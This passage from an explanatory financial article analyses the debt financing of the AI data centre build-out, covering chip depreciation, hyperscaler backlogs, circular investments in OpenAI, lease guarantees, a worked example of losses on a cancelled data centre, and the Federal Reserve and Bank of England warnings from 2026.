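| 3 years | $11.8bn |
| 5 years | $8.2bn |
| 6 years | $7.3bn |

The life of the chips therefore matters more than the interest rate. Doubling the rate to 10% would add about $2 billion a year, while shortening the equipment's life from five years to three would add $3.6 billion.

People disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. In an essay on interest.co.nz, Brian Judge argues that chips are "effectively unusable after 3–5 years", so chips that secure a loan may lose value faster than the borrower repays it. Britzman told City AM that cloud companies still found renters for Nvidia's A100, a six-year-old chip. That is good evidence that old chips do not become useless, but companies have rented them out during a shortage. In a glut, customers would leave the oldest chips first,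 because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

Cheap Chinese models put pressure on AI companies' revenue. Some are free for anyone to download and run. If competition from them cut the price of an AI task by 80%, customers would have to buy five times as many tasks for revenue to stay the same. Usage may well grow that much as prices fall, since many uses of AI are not worth paying for at current prices.

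Free Chinese models affect some companies more than others. A business that runs one still has to rent computing power, and it may rent it from Amazon or Microsoft. The most exposed companies are those that sell access to their own models, such as OpenAI. Oracle and others with large OpenAI contracts are exposed indirectly, which is probably why traders bid up the price of insurance on Oracle's debt in response to the Chinese models.

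At the end of 2026, the evidence on current demand was good, but the evidence on demand in later years, which matters more, was poor. The companies' earnings had grown quickly, and builders were short of capacity. Boloor told Paoli that the main bottleneck was electricity, not a lack of customers, and warned that companies might build faster than the North American grid could supply power. An unpowered data centre is expensive even in a boom, because its chips age and interest is due on its debt while it earns nothing.

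Investors kept changing their minds about future demand. In one week of November, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley compared the problem to financing cars before anyone had seen one, and asked Axios, "how do we know what that car is worth in five years?"

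In June the BIS gave a reason to expect overbuilding even if demand is strong. Each large company believes that only a few will dominate the market, so each spends heavily to be one of them, Fortune (2026) reports. If five companies each build enough for 30% of the market, together they will have built 50% more than customers need. The BIS accepted studies in which AI cut the time spent on particular tasks by 20% to 50%, but customers may keep most of that benefit if too many data centres compete for their business.

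### What the $1.45 trillion of orders covers

The companies' best reply is that they are building for customers who have already signed contracts. Nikkei's July article cited a $1.45 trillion backlog of contracted revenue at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. That is close to the $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt", so a reader could easily conclude that the two nearly cancel out.

The two totals cover different companies, however. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had about $957 billion of the commitments, and their backlog was about one and a half times that. Oracle and Meta, which are not in the backlog figure, had the other $694 billion. Oracle has a large backlog of its own, much of it from OpenAI. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it depends on advertisers continuing to spend.

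The comparison also went out of date quickly. By the end of September, Alphabet and Amazon alone had $1.47 trillion of commitments, more than the backlog Nikkei had cited for three companies in July. Their backlogs had probably grown too, but anyone using the July figure as a defence in November was comparing an outdated backlog with more recent commitments.

Some of the customers are AI companies in which the sellers have invested. In January 2026 Microsoft said that about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog came from OpenAI, of which it owned roughly 27%. Amazon signed a $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November 2025. In February it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn promised to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's computing power. If Microsoft's share had not changed by July and Amazon's backlog included both contracts, the calculation in billions of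 dollars is

(0.45 × 625 + 38 + 100)/1,450 ≈ 0.29.

On those assumptions, OpenAI alone accounted for about 29% of the $1.45 trillion. Together, all the customers that the sellers had helped to fund accounted for a larger share, because Amazon and Alphabet also invest in OpenAI's rival Anthropic and supply its computing power, as Cape Fear Advisors notes.

In the simplest such deal, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which signs a contract to spend $10 billion on computing over five years. The cloud company's backlog grows by $10 billion, but this is only its own money coming back slowly, and it must pay for chips and electricity to earn it. It gains a stake in the AI company, which is worth having only if the AI company finds other customers.

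The real deals are less circular. Even if Amazon pays the full $50 billion, that will cover only 36% of what OpenAI has promised to spend with Amazon. OpenAI has to find the rest from its own sales and from other investors. So the orders are evidence of real demand, but weaker evidence than the same orders from a bank or a carmaker, because the buyer's ability to pay depends on investors staying enthusiastic about AI.

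Many new data centre leases also last much longer than the contracts in Microsoft's backlog. The leases run for 15 to 20 years, while Microsoft said in January that its backlog had an average length of about two and a half years and that it would earn about a quarter of it within 12 months. Microsoft's leases that had not yet started stood at $329.1 billion at the end of June, up from $196.6 billion three months earlier, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

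A café chain might agree to buy Marlow's bread for three years, and the bakery might sign its ten-year lease because of that deal. The chain's orders may comfortably cover the rent for those three years, but Marlow will still have to pay $168,000 in rent over the remaining seven, whether or not the chain renews.

Chip orders match the backlog better than the leases do. Alphabet expects its suppliers to fulfil most of its long-term agreements by 2030, within the period that many customer contracts cover. The backlog is therefore fairly reassuring about the purchases in Nikkei's total, but much less so about the leases. It is also revenue, not profit, so the companies will have to spend part of it on running the data centres before they can use any to pay rent.

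### Borrowing against somebody else's promise

The hyperscalers' own borrowing is only part of the debt that the build-out adds to the financial system. Suppliers and developers also borrow against the hyperscalers' promises, and can do so "before the hyperscalers make any payments or recognize liabilities", according to Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by Axios.

Marlow's landlord can also take the bakery's signed ten-year lease to a bank and borrow $150,000 to finish the shop. Marlow has paid nothing and its balance sheet has not changed, but the landlord now has $150,000 of new debt because of Marlow's promise. Similarly, the oven maker might show its bank Marlow's order and borrow to buy steel.

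This explains how companies with weak credit can borrow so much. A lender to a small developer is relying on the tenant. It also explains why a hyperscaler's decision to build less could hurt companies it has never borrowed from. Memory makers such as Micron have grown quickly because of hyperscalers' orders, and a supplier that expands its factories to fill them will be left with the extra capacity if the orders stop.

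Data centre debt can then be resold. A letter to the US Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in January, describes how PIMCO turned the debt of Meta's Louisiana project into tradable securities. Meta's rent will repay whoever holds them. Investors who buy them on the market may know little about the data centre.

On 17 August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a large campus in Ohio, Cape Fear Advisors reports. SB Energy is the developer and OpenAI is the tenant. Nvidia would pay if OpenAI became insolvent or failed to pay what it owed, and the maximum declines over 20 years. The guarantee is almost as large as the $115 billion total that Cape Fear Advisors found at all seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count, based on figures from before the Nvidia agreement.

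Nvidia's guarantee makes the campus much easier to finance, but it also exposes Nvidia to a default by a customer for its own chips. OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed. Nvidia would then be less able to honor the guarantee because its own sales would also be falling.

### One cancelled data centre

Nvidia's Ohio guarantee takes effect only when each lease begins. If a tenant failed while its building was still under construction, the developer and its lenders would bear the loss. A hypothetical project with round numbers shows how the losses would be divided.

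A developer signs a 15-year lease with an AI company for $1 billion a year. The developer plans a data centre that will cost $10 billion, not counting the chips, which the tenant will supply. The developer and its partners put in $2 billion. Banks lend $6 billion and have first claim on the site. A private credit fund and a life insurer lend $1 billion each at a higher interest rate, but get nothing until the banks have their money back.

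Just before the opening, investors lose faith in the AI company. It goes bankrupt and cancels the lease. In this example, nobody has guaranteed the rent, and the developer recovers nothing from the bankruptcy.

The developer looks for another tenant, but other AI companies are cutting back too. The best offer would leave $550 million a year after running costs. A buyer who wants a 10% return will pay

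$550 million/0.10 = $5.5 billion

for the site. The developer has no other income with which to pay its lenders, so it has to sell.

| Who put in the money | Amount | Share of the sale | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and partners | $2.0bn | $0 | $2.0bn |
| Private credit fund | $1.0bn | $0 | $1.0bn |
| Life insurer | $1.0bn | $0 | $1.0bn |
| Banks | $6.0bn | $5.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Total | $10.0bn | $5.5bn | $4.5bn |

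The banks provided most of the money and lose about 8% of it. The insurer loses its whole investment but still owes its policyholders the same pensions and annuities. If it has $10 billion of capital to absorb losses, this loss uses up a tenth of it. The insurer will probably stop buying data centre debt for a while and may sell other bonds. The fund's investors may ask for their money back, and a bank that lent to the fund will want to know what else the fund owns.

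One such failure would do little harm to a large insurer. It would be more dangerous if many tenants failed together, because every developer would then be looking for new tenants while every lender was trying to sell. The $5.5 billion price in the example depends on there still being demand for the building.

If a hyperscaler had guaranteed the lenders' money, it would pay the $2.5 billion that the banks, fund and insurer had lost, and the developer's partners would lose the same as before. If a hyperscaler had signed the lease itself, it would have to keep paying rent for a building it did not need, and the lenders might lose nothing. So the risk to the financial system depends heavily on who the tenant is. Rent from Microsoft is much safer for an insurer than rent from a young AI company, even though a bad investment by Microsoft wastes just as much money.

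Lenders seem to have noticed the risk. Brill writes that they increasingly prefer finished projects to ones under construction, and want faster repayment and stronger leases. This will protect future lenders, but it may leave some developers unable to borrow enough to finish buildings they have started.

### What the Federal Reserve found

The Fed's financial stability report of 13 November had a section on debt in the data centre build-out, which none of the previous five editions had, according to Lichtenberg. The section focused more on the commitments linking companies than on the total amount of debt. In a passage that Cape Fear Advisors quotes, the Fed wrote that the largest technology companies "may absorb losses" in a downturn through their links with weaker borrowers, and that their exposure may be "substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance ...".

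Chipmakers' guarantees are one of those links. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains that makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, sometimes guarantee what the chips will be worth later, so that a smaller company can borrow against them to buy more. If GPU prices fell sharply, the maker would owe money on chips it had already sold while finding it harder to sell new ones.

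The Fed nevertheless judged the banking system sound and resilient. It said banks' capital was near record levels and overall household and business debt was moderate, 樊 reports. The banks' exposure of nearly $1 trillion to the build-out mostly measures how much they have lent or promised to lend. The example of the invented data centre shows why their losses could be much smaller.

The holders of riskier debt looked less secure. Life insurers and business development companies, which are funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, hold some of the junior debt that would lose money first. The business development companies were already limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more money than they were putting in.

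The Fed compared the build-out with the telecom boom of the late 1990s and thought investment might soon outpace it. Zandi had compared it a year earlier with the internet companies of the same period, which relied on shares and venture capital and had little debt. The telecom comparison is closer, because telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many of them failed when customers did not appear in time, and their lenders lost money, although people later used the cable. Today's biggest builders are much more profitable than the telecom companies were, and the Fed noted that their cash flow had reduced their need for debt until 2026.

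It also reported a survey in which 87% of financial professionals named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The groups were small, with 20 of 23 people naming AI in the later survey and 10 of 20 in the spring. Their worries included high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complicated financing, so the survey doesn't show how many of them think the companies have borrowed too much.

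John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was less concerned in August. "I'm not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now," he said in The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026), citing the borrowers' high earnings. He is right about the hyperscalers, but their earnings don't show that their landlords and customers are safe. At a meeting Williams chaired in May, the New York Fed (2026) asked outside advisers, "Where is the leverage actually sitting?"

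In the same article in The Star, Torsten Slok of Apollo noted that the build-out was less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. But Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average about 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, or 55% of the housing peak. The danger in the housing boom also came from the banks, which had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage debt and had very little capital to absorb the losses. The Fed sees no such weakness in the banks today.

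### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

The Bank of England was more worried. On 26 November it estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That includes debt they have already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the usual five companies and SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in February.

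The $4 trillion estimate matches the sum of Nikkei's November total of $3.2 trillion and the $800 billion of debt that Michael Barr of the Fed expected seven companies to have by the end of the year, though the lists of companies differ. Faisal notes that the Bank did not present the estimate as a loss.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. A large company can invest in, buy from and sell to the same business, EconoTimes reports. If that business fails, the company loses an investment, a customer and a supplier at once. In a letter to the G20 countries, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also listed debt in circular AI deals among the weaknesses of financial markets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related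 financial system risks*.

The Bank mainly feared that several problems would arrive at once. Governments have more debt than before, so they have less room to rescue an economy. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to buy government bonds, and losses on AI shares could force some investors to sell those bonds too. AI borrowing could then add to a crisis even if it were too small to cause one by itself.

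So far that has not happened. The autumn's swings in AI shares were a mild test, and the Bank found that spillovers between markets had been limited and the UK financial system had been resilient. It was cautious about the effects of a larger fall in expected AI revenue, when the commitments themselves "could come under strain", as quoted by Morningstar.

Neither central bank has published an estimate of how much lenders and insurers would lose in such a fall. The Bank of England is testing how private markets would behave under stress, which may help to produce one. It plans to publish an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter. Brill expects the hyperscalers to be shortest of cash that year.
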